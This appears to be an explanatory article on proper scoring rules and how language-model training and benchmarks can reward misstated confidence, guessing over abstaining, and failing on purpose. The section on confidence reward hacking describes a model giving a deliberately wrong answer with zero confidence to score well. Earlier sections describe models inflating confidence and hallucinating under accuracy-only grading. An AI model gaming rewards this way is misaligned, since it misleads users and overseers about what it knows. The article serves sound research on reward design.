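# When AI systems optimize the scoring rule instead of their beliefs about the world

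## What a proper scoring rule promises, and on what conditions

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Meteorologists were looking for such formulas around 1950 to grade forecasts of rain. Forecasting websites now use them to rank their users, and AI developers use them to test and train language models. Scoring also creates an incentive, because a forecaster who knows the formula can work out which forecast will score best, and that forecast may differ from what the forecaster expects to happen. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. This guarantee is a theorem, and the training and testing of AI systems often break its conditions.

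A forecaster's report is the probability it states, which goes into the scoring formula. Its belief is the probability that its information supports, whether or not it states that probability. A program can have a belief in this sense without having a mind. If a program has read ten news articles about an election, and together they support a 70% chance that the incumbent wins, then its belief is 70%, even if it prints 95%.

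The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two scoring rules on the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The forecaster believes the probability is 1/6, or about 17%. Under the naive rule, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under the log score, it is the natural logarithm of that probability. Higher scores are better under both rules.

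| Report for "six" | Expected naive score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% (the belief) | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

The naive rule gives more points to forecasts nearer the truth, but a forecaster who believes 17% expects a higher score from reporting 5%, and the highest from reporting 0%. With belief p and report r, the expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is a straight line in r with slope 2p − 1. The best report is therefore 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it, so someone with a belief of 51% does best by claiming certainty. Statisticians call the naive rule the linear score, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

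### Brier, log and spherical scores

Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Three rules that do reward the honest report are:

- The Brier score, (r − y)², the squared gap between report and outcome. Lower is better, so as a reward it takes a minus sign.
- The log score, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Higher is better. The best possible value is 0 and there is no worst.
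- The spherical score, which is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

A report of 80% on an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.04, a log score of −0.22 and a spherical score of 0.97. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64, −1.61 and 0.24. The rules differ most at the extremes. Moving a report from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the move lowers the log score by 2.3 but worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02.

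In Gneiting and Raftery's definition, a scoring rule is proper if, for every belief, no report has a better expected score than the belief itself. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Plain accuracy, which gives one point when the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens and nothing otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster with a belief of 60% gets the same score for reporting 51%, 60% or 99%, and so has no reason to misstate their confidence but also no reason to report it truthfully.

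The quadratic rule is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyze the weather. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

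There are infinitely many proper rules, and the same kind of graph describes them all. For a fixed report r, the expected score is a straight line in the belief p, because it is an average of two fixed numbers with weights p and 1 − p. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted at each belief, forms a curve. The rule is proper exactly when every straight line touches this curve at p = r and never rises above it. The curve must therefore be convex, or bowl-shaped. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule, with scores that can be read off its tangent lines.

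The Brier score includes the naive score as one of its terms. Written as a reward and summed over both outcomes ("six" and "not six"), it equals twice the naive score, minus [r² + (1 − r)²], minus 1. The bracketed term is smallest when the report r is one half and grows as r approaches 0 or 1, at just the rate needed to cancel the naive rule's incentive to exaggerate toward those extremes.

### The loss that honesty cannot avoid

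For the Brier score the guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the loss is r². So the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. So no other report does as well as the honest one.

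The other term, p(1 − p), is the loss that an honest forecaster cannot avoid. It depends on how uncertain the event is given the forecaster's information. It is 5/36, or about 0.14, for the die, reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a coin toss, and is zero when the outcome is certain. An example in Brier's paper shows both terms. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44. These scores are doubled because Brier summed the squared gaps for both rain and no rain. Halved, they are 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, and 0.22, which adds (0.2 − 0.3)².

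Every proper rule splits this way into an unavoidable part, which Waghmare and Ziegel call an entropy, and a penalty for misreporting, which they call a divergence. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

Scores on different questions can't be compared directly. A forecaster of coin tosses who loses 0.25 per question may be flawless, while a forecaster of sunrises who loses 0.01 is doing badly. Gneiting and Raftery therefore allow direct comparison only between forecasters who faced exactly the same situations. Even then, properness determines only which report is best, not which of two wrong reports is worse. Two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders on the same questions, however much data comes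 in, because the rules penalize the same misreport differently.

### Calibration and resolution

The formula above concerns a single question. Over many questions, the meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts, and the split separates two virtues that people easily confuse. Sort the forecasts by the probability reported. Then

average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

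Reliability is the average squared gap between each reported probability and how often the event happened when the forecaster reported that probability. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the event's overall frequency. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, and the forecaster has no control over it.

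Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Reliability and resolution are both 0, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.21. Another says 80% on 40 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 turn out wet. The 10% forecasts are calibrated, but it rained on only 60% of the days given 80%, so reliability is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060. The total is 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.166. The overconfident forecaster deserves the better (lower) score, because the calibrated one's forecasts did not distinguish days when rain was more likely from days when it was less likely.

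Siegert's derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* also explains what the parts mean. Suppose we replace each reported probability with the observed frequency of the event on the days it was reported, so that "80%" becomes 60%. Reliability is exactly how much this relabelling improves the Brier score (here from 0.166 to 0.150). Resolution is exactly how much the relabelled forecasts beat a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Anyone with enough past data can therefore repair poor calibration afterwards, but Zhu and Ebert point out in their notes on forecast verification that no statistical correction of this kind can add resolution. The remaining 0.150 is the average of p(1 − p) over the 100 days, the unavoidable loss from the earlier formula.

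A proper score penalizes both poor calibration and poor resolution. Measures of calibration alone, such as the expected calibration error common in AI research, leave out resolution, so a forecaster who says 30% every day would get a perfect score if the event happened on 30% of days.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how well informed a forecaster is. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, and they divide its shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is the difference between the forecast that all the available news would support and the one supported by the articles the model read. The reporting gap is the difference between the forecast those articles support and the one the model gives. Properness makes it optimal to close the reporting gap, but an honest forecaster can still score poorly if it is badly informed.

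### Six conditions

The proof was short because it assumed the following conditions without stating them.

1. The forecaster maximizes expected score and nothing else. Suppose a forecaster pays the Brier loss but also earns a side reward of b × r, perhaps because users like confident answers. The best report becomes p + b/2 (or 1, if that is more than 1). With b = 0.1, the forecaster should overstate every belief by five percentage points. The Brier loss is flat around the honest report, where an error of one point costs only 0.0001, so even a tiny side reward of this form shifts the report a little. Wanting to come first is also a different goal from wanting a high score, and Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, show that honesty can stop being the best strategy when only the top scorer wins a prize.

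2. Someone fixes the question in advance, along with its weight in the total. The algebra compared different reports on one and the same question. If the forecaster can choose what to answer, or if the weight depends on how things turn out, then the comparison is between different questions, and the unavoidable loss p(1 − p) becomes something to shop around for.

3. Each score counts separately and linearly. A sum of proper scores is proper, so averaging over a test set does no harm. Other ways of combining scores can. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent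 forecasts grows.

4. The rule applies uncut. An unlimited log score is awkward, because one confident mistake can outweigh everything else, so people who use it tend to limit it. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Ye and colleagues put a floor under the probability in their log score and observe that exact properness then fails. The damage depends on where the cut falls. Under Metaculus's limit on reports, a forecaster with a belief of 40% still does best by reporting 40%.

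5. The outcome that enters the score is the event that the question asked about. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and the grader accepts every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones. The report with the best expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%, the probability of passing the grader.

6. The report does not affect the event. The proof moved r while p stayed put. If the forecast itself changes what people do, then p depends on r, and a forecaster can lower the "unavoidable" loss p(1 − p) by choosing a report that makes the event more predictable.

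Because the first condition concerns the expected score, an exaggerated report can still beat an honest one on most questions. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Under Metaculus's version of the log score, a report of 90% earns 85 points if the event happens, while an honest report earns 68. If the event doesn't happen, the exaggerated report loses 232 points and the honest one loses 132. Exaggeration therefore scores higher four times in five but lower on average, and over a handful of questions it will often look like skill.

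### Reasoning, training and selection

None of this explains how a system comes to optimize the score. That can happen in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence.

A system may reason about the scoring rule, as humans do. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. A language model can do the same if it knows the rule, and developers sometimes provide it. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a Brier-type rule with worked examples and an instruction, in capital letters, for the model to maximize its score.

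However, a model may know a scoring rule and still not act on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open language models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining t points, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded t. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although the rate should have risen. Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Moon cites earlier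 tests in which four much stronger models abstained more often as t rose, though they still answered too often.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider it a strong assumption that a language model wants a good score at all. They asked models for the probability of a medical diagnosis, with and without telling them that squared error would be used to score the answer. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this changed the reports about as little as asking again did. This is weaker evidence than Moon's, since a model that already reported its belief would have no reason to change its report under a proper rule. But there are signs that the reports did not fully reflect the models' beliefs. Across all 16 pairings of model and dataset, the models' decisions to diagnose or not carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities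 lacked. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

Training can push a system toward the score without any such reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, choosing each word at random with probabilities set by its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A reward function gives each answer a number, and an update then shifts the parameters slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to that prompt. After many thousands of updates, the model produces the kind of answer the reward favored. This can happen even if the model has never seen the scoring formula, and its habits may persist in settings where no one scores its answers.

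The most common reward in this kind of training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on question answering with that reward and tested it on six other question sets. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. When they added a Brier term to the reward, the gap was 0.21. Ye and colleagues used the negative Brier score itself as the reward, training on 1,028 real events, and cut their model's loss on later events from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs to 2.

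An improper reward affects models in the same way. When *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) replaced the Brier score with a rescaled naive rule in training, the models' probabilities tended to saturate (cluster near 0 and 1), as the straight-line formula predicts. But saturation alone doesn't show that a rule is improper. In one of the four combinations of model and task, probabilities also saturated under the Brier score, which is proper, and the log score did better.

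Selection can work even if no individual forecaster reasons about the scoring rule or changes how it forecasts. A developer saves many versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the best score on a validation set, as Ye and colleagues did. If the score favors exaggeration, the version the developer keeps is more likely to exaggerate, even if no version was ever rewarded for it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes the same process among people. Forecasters who share their insights help their rivals, so over time they fall in the rankings below those who share less. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. That figure has no comparison group of ordinary users, and it probably reflects reasoning about the rule as well as selection, since one of the ten admitted to commenting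 less after realizing that it was better not to share.

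## Unequal penalties and capped scores

Most tests of language models don't require a probability. A grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows the answers to 60, and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about ten right and finish with about 70 points and 30 false answers. If it says "I don't know" to all 40, it will finish with 60 points and no false answers, and rank lower. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance p of being right is above zero, because a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0.

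Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang use this incentive to explain why language models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and in a 2026 *Nature* article, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". In their account, hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will sometimes produce invalid ones. Later training could remove many of these errors, but developers judge their models by test results, and most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

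If Kalai and colleagues are right, adding another hallucination test won't solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a single test can eliminate because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on every test that counts only right answers, so they want to change how the main tests are scored.

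*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which pose hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. A ninth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but its rubric suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair reply with minor hallucinations.

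The arithmetic shows that guessing raises the expected score, and an experiment by Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, gives some idea of how strongly models respond. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model questions about a set of documents, and for a third of the questions they removed both documents that contained the answer. Before training, the model declined to answer 27% of those questions, as judged by a second language model. After training with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, it declined only 6%. Its accuracy on them rose from 11% to 21%, so it scored better on the test, although nearly four in five replies were still not correct. When the reward also included a Brier term for stated confidence, the trained model declined 25%.

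### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. The test announces a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive if p is above t and negative if p is below it, so the model should answer exactly when its belief exceeds the threshold.

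At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 90% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. On the 100-question test, the model that guessed now scores 70 − 90 = −20 points, while the model that abstained when unsure still scores 60. Ordinary accuracy grading sets t = 0, so there is no penalty and any guess is worthwhile.

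Whoever chooses t must judge how bad a false answer is relative to how good a right one is. A penalty of 3 means one false answer cancels out three right ones, which may suit a medical reference tool but be far too strict for brainstorming.

A grader can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the incentive. But a model also has to act on the threshold, and small models hardly changed their behavior as t rose in Moon's experiment, described earlier, which scored answers this way. Better scoring of tests may therefore do little for such models unless developers also use it in training.

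### From one threshold to a full scoring rule

An abstention test shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and their scores don't reflect the difference in confidence.

A small change to the scoring gives the model a reason to report its full probability. The model answers every question and states a confidence c. The grader then draws a threshold t at random, counts the model as having answered if c is above t, and otherwise counts it as having abstained. A model that states its true belief gets the outcome with the higher expected score at every threshold, so it has no reason to state a different one. Tan and colleagues, extending earlier work, prove that averaging the score over thresholds always gives a proper rule, which is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight.

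The scoring rule depends on how often the grader draws each threshold. If it draws low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² on average and a wrong one earns −c². This equals one point for correctness minus the Brier score, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns c on average and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this rule the Brier-log Hybrid because it behaves like a scaled-down Brier reward at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence.

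The thresholds also determine how much a misreport lowers the expected score. Suppose a model's belief p is 0.7. If it states 0.9, the grader counts it as answering at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it should have abstained. If it states 0.5, the grader counts it as abstaining at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where it should have answered. A wrong decision at threshold t lowers the expected score by |t − p|/(1 − t), so at the same distance from the belief, mistakes at higher thresholds lose more. The Brier rule weights thresholds by the density 2(1 − t), which cancels this effect exactly, so overstating and understating by the same amount are penalized equally. When all thresholds are equally likely, the effect remains and overstating is penalized more.

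### Two errors of the same size

The log score penalizes errors unequally too. With a belief of 0.7, a report of 0.9 and a report of 0.5 are both wrong by 0.2. The Brier score charges (0.2)² = 0.04 for either. For the log score, the formula for the divergence gives

- 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 for reporting 0.9;
- 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 for reporting 0.5.

The penalty for the exaggerated report is nearly twice as large. The pattern is mirrored for a belief of 0.3, where the penalty is 0.154 for reporting 0.1 and 0.082 for reporting 0.5. The log score therefore penalizes errors toward 0 or 1 more than equally large errors toward the middle.

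A forecaster that reports its belief exactly incurs neither penalty, so the asymmetry gives it no reason to misreport. The asymmetry matters when a model can't state its belief exactly, for instance because it has only a few phrases to choose from. If it can say only "50%" or "90%", it should switch to "90%" when its belief passes 70% (the midpoint) under the Brier score, or 73% under the log score. Tan and colleagues prove that, with a limited menu and a proper rule, one of the two options immediately above and below the belief is always a best report, and which one depends on the rule.

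Noise has a similar effect. Suppose a model's reports are equally likely to land 20 percentage points above or below its aim. Under the Brier score, a model with a belief of 70% should still aim at 70%. Under the log score, it should aim at about 64%, because high misses lower the expected score much more than low ones. If the misses are only 10 points, the best aim is about 68%. A language model's reports are noisy in this way because it samples its words at random and has had a limited number of training updates. Training can therefore push its average report away from its belief even though the rule is strictly proper.

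Uncertainty about the belief itself gives a model no reason to lean toward the error with the smaller penalty, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it does. For any fixed report, the expected score is linear in p, the model's chance of being right, so only the average of p matters. A model that thinks p is equally likely to be 60% or 80% should therefore report 70% under every proper rule.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

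Tan and colleagues ordered several reward rules from those that are lenient toward overconfidence to those that are lenient toward underconfidence. They define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence c when its probability of being right is p. A rule has an overconfidence bias if, for every p and every gap δ, the penalty for stating p + δ is smaller than the penalty for stating p − δ, and an underconfidence bias if it is always larger.

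In their proofs, each rule has a weight v(t), and the penalty is an area, the integral of v(t) × |t − p| over the values of t between p and c. The table shows the weights and the penalties when p = 0.7. Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k are two families of rules they constructed, and a larger k moves a rule further toward its end of the spectrum.

| Rule | Weight v(t) | Penalty for stating 0.9 | Penalty for stating 0.5 |
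|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | proportional to 1/(t + 0.001) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | proportional to 1/(t + 0.25) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier plus correctness | 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | proportional to 1/(1.25 − t) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

If the weight falls as t rises, the rule penalizes errors below the belief more than errors above it, and the reverse holds if the weight rises. Grading only right or wrong has no bias under the definition because it penalizes nothing. It is at the overconfident end because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows. All six rules reward correctness, and all but the first also reward calibration. A model trained on the Brier or log score alone can earn a nearly perfect reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence, a problem covered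 in the next section.

The experiments used three small open models: Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The models trained on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two of ten supplied documents. In HotpotQA-Modified, both relevant documents are missing for a third of the questions, one is missing for another third, and neither is missing for the rest. The models wrote an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The next table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

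| Model and dataset | Right or wrong only | Over-1000 | Over-4 | Brier | Under-4 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 32 | 18 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | 57 | 8 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 33 | 33 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | 55 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified | 38 | 33 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Gemma 4, HotpotQA-Modified | 59 | 39 | 9 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
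| Qwen 3, DeepMath | 45 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Overconfidence generally falls from left to right, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues name one exception, Qwen 3 on DeepMath. There, two rules that the table omits, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1, left the model overconfident by 27 and 35 points, far more than the rules next to them on the spectrum. The researchers attribute this to the many replies in an invalid format, which affected accuracy and therefore the gap between confidence and accuracy.

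Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 answered 25% of BigMath questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 95%. Training for correctness alone raised its accuracy to 67% and its average confidence to 99%, so the gap between them shrank only because accuracy rose. Training with the Brier term produced the same accuracy, but with an average confidence of 69%.

The evidence that asymmetry matters is weaker. In five of the six rows without the formatting problem, the model ended up more overconfident under Overconfidence-4 than under Underconfidence-4, by 2 to 8 points. But the two rules also differ in strength. For a model with a belief of 0.7, the penalty for stating 0.9 is more than four times as large under Underconfidence-4 as under Overconfidence-4. These models started out very overconfident, so in a training run of fixed length, a stronger penalty on high reports would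 probably lower their confidence further, regardless of the penalty on low reports. An experiment that varied the asymmetry while holding the average penalty constant would separate the two explanations.

Average overconfidence near zero can also hide large errors in opposite directions. With the Brier term, Qwen 2.5 was overconfident by only 2 points across BigMath, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and overconfident by 19 on the hardest third. Its confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but did not fully reflect which problems were hard for it, which is more a failure of resolution than of calibration.

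Strong penalties on confident errors may also reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 42% accuracy when rewarded for correctness alone, 41% with the Brier term, and 26% with the Hybrid. The Hybrid showed no such loss on BigMath, where its accuracy was 67%.

### Capping the log score

To stop one confident mistake from outweighing everything else, developers can limit either the log score or the reported probability, and these limits have different effects.

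Suppose a designer floors the score at ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so that no forecast can do worse than that. A forecaster believes that an event has a 2% chance. The honest report has an expected score of

0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98 = −0.098.

A report of 0% scores −4.6 if the event happens, because of the floor, and a perfect 0 if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.02 × (−4.6) = −0.092, which is better than the expected score for an honest report of 2%. Lowering a report below 1% doesn't change the score if the event happens and raises it slightly if it doesn't.

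A designer could leave the scoring formula unchanged but clip the reported probabilities, so that the formula treats anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

| Report, with a belief of 2% | Expected score, score floored | Expected score, report clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.092 | −0.102 |
| 1% | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| 2% | −0.098 | −0.098 |

With clipping, honest reporting again earns the best expected score. Clipping a report of 0% changes both probabilities, to 1% for the event and 99% against it, so the forecaster no longer gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen. The floor changes only the score for when the event happens, so a forecaster who reports 0% still gets a perfect score when it doesn't.

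The floor distorts reports even for beliefs above the floored probability. With a floor at ln 0.01, reporting 0% has a higher expected score than honest reporting for every belief below about 2.7%, and reporting 100% does for every belief above about 97.3%. The lower break-even belief is roughly e (2.718) times the floored probability, so a floor at ln 0.001 affects beliefs below about 0.27%. The gain per question is small, 0.006 in the example. But training on thousands of questions about rare events consistently pushes a model toward reporting 0%, and its users can then no longer tell a 2% risk from an impossible event.

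The floored log score that Ye and colleagues used has this defect. Their questions often have several possible outcomes, and the same trick works on those. With beliefs of 96%, 2% and 2% and a floor of ln 0.01, an honest report has an expected score of −0.196, while putting 100% on the favorite has an expected score of −0.184. If the rules allowed only reports that gave every outcome at least 1%, the floor would never apply and the trick would not work. The defect doesn't affect their main results, because they used the Brier score for that training and the log score only in a side experiment on the training algorithm.

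Metaculus instead limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps honesty optimal for beliefs in that range. Someone who believes an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to report 0.1%, which looks the same as a sincere forecast of 0.1%. Penalties can still be severe. On the site's Baseline score, where a forecast of 50% earns 0, the best possible result on a yes-or-no question is +99.9 and the worst is −897, so one confident mistake can cancel almost nine near-perfect forecasts.

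Tan and colleagues also adjust the stated confidence, converting n into (n + 0.5)/101, so 0 becomes about 0.5% and 100 becomes about 99.5%. Limits like this also reduce the damage when a grader records the wrong outcome, as a later section explains.

Another option is a bounded rule such as the Brier score, whose maximum penalty on a yes-or-no question is 1, or 2 if it sums over both outcomes. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model to assign probabilities to a list of options, using a loss that included both the Brier score and the log score. The sum is strictly proper, and its penalties are less unequal than those of the log score alone. With a belief of 0.7, stating 0.9 raises the expected penalty by 0.234 and stating 0.5 raises it by 0.162, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.9. But the sum is still unbounded because the log score is, so a designer who needs a firm limit still has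 to clip the reports or drop the log score.

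## Answering wrongly on purpose to earn a good confidence score

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right. Unlike a meteorologist, who forecasts an event that someone else has chosen, the model writes the answer and can therefore make the event easier to predict. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a minor treaty dating from 1847. It can reply "1847, 60%", but it can also guarantee a perfect confidence score by replying "banana, 0%", since that answer is certainly wrong.

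Let p be the model's belief that its answer is right. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "1847". The loss for "banana" is zero because the model is certain that answer is wrong. A forecaster can't avoid the p(1 − p) loss when the question is fixed, but here the model can change the question by changing its answer. Nonsense therefore scores better than an honest attempt unless the model is certain it is right. Even a model that is 95% sure of its answer expects to lose about 0.05 by giving it.

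The stated confidence in "banana, 0%" is honest because it matches the model's belief. The problem is the answer, which properness doesn't cover. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for giving a wrong answer or none, with confidence near zero, because that scores better than an honest attempt. The model doesn't need to plan this. It only has to produce a few such replies by chance during reinforcement learning. If these replies get more reward than its honest attempts at the same question, the updates make them more common.

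### Adding a reward for correctness

The natural remedy is to reward right answers as well as accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues did so in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. With stated confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

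p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

Stating c = p removes the last term and leaves p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. "1847, 60%" now has an expected reward of 0.36, and "banana, 0%" still gets 0.

If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative for any belief below one half. If the log score replaces the Brier term, the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for beliefs below about 0.65. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt for several values of p. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 in every row, so failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward wherever the entry is negative.

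| Reward | p = 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Log alone | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.33 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many of them. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a number for its confidence. It answered 39.7% of HotpotQA test questions correctly before training, 63.0% after training for correctness alone and 62.1% after RLCR, so the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. The expected calibration error was 0.37 with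 correctness alone and 0.03 with RLCR.

RLCR also made the stated confidence more informative. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.50 after training for correctness alone, no better than chance, and 0.69 after RLCR. The researchers also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. This did slightly worse than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 and a calibration error of 0.07, and it required running two models.

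### Models that gave up on hard questions

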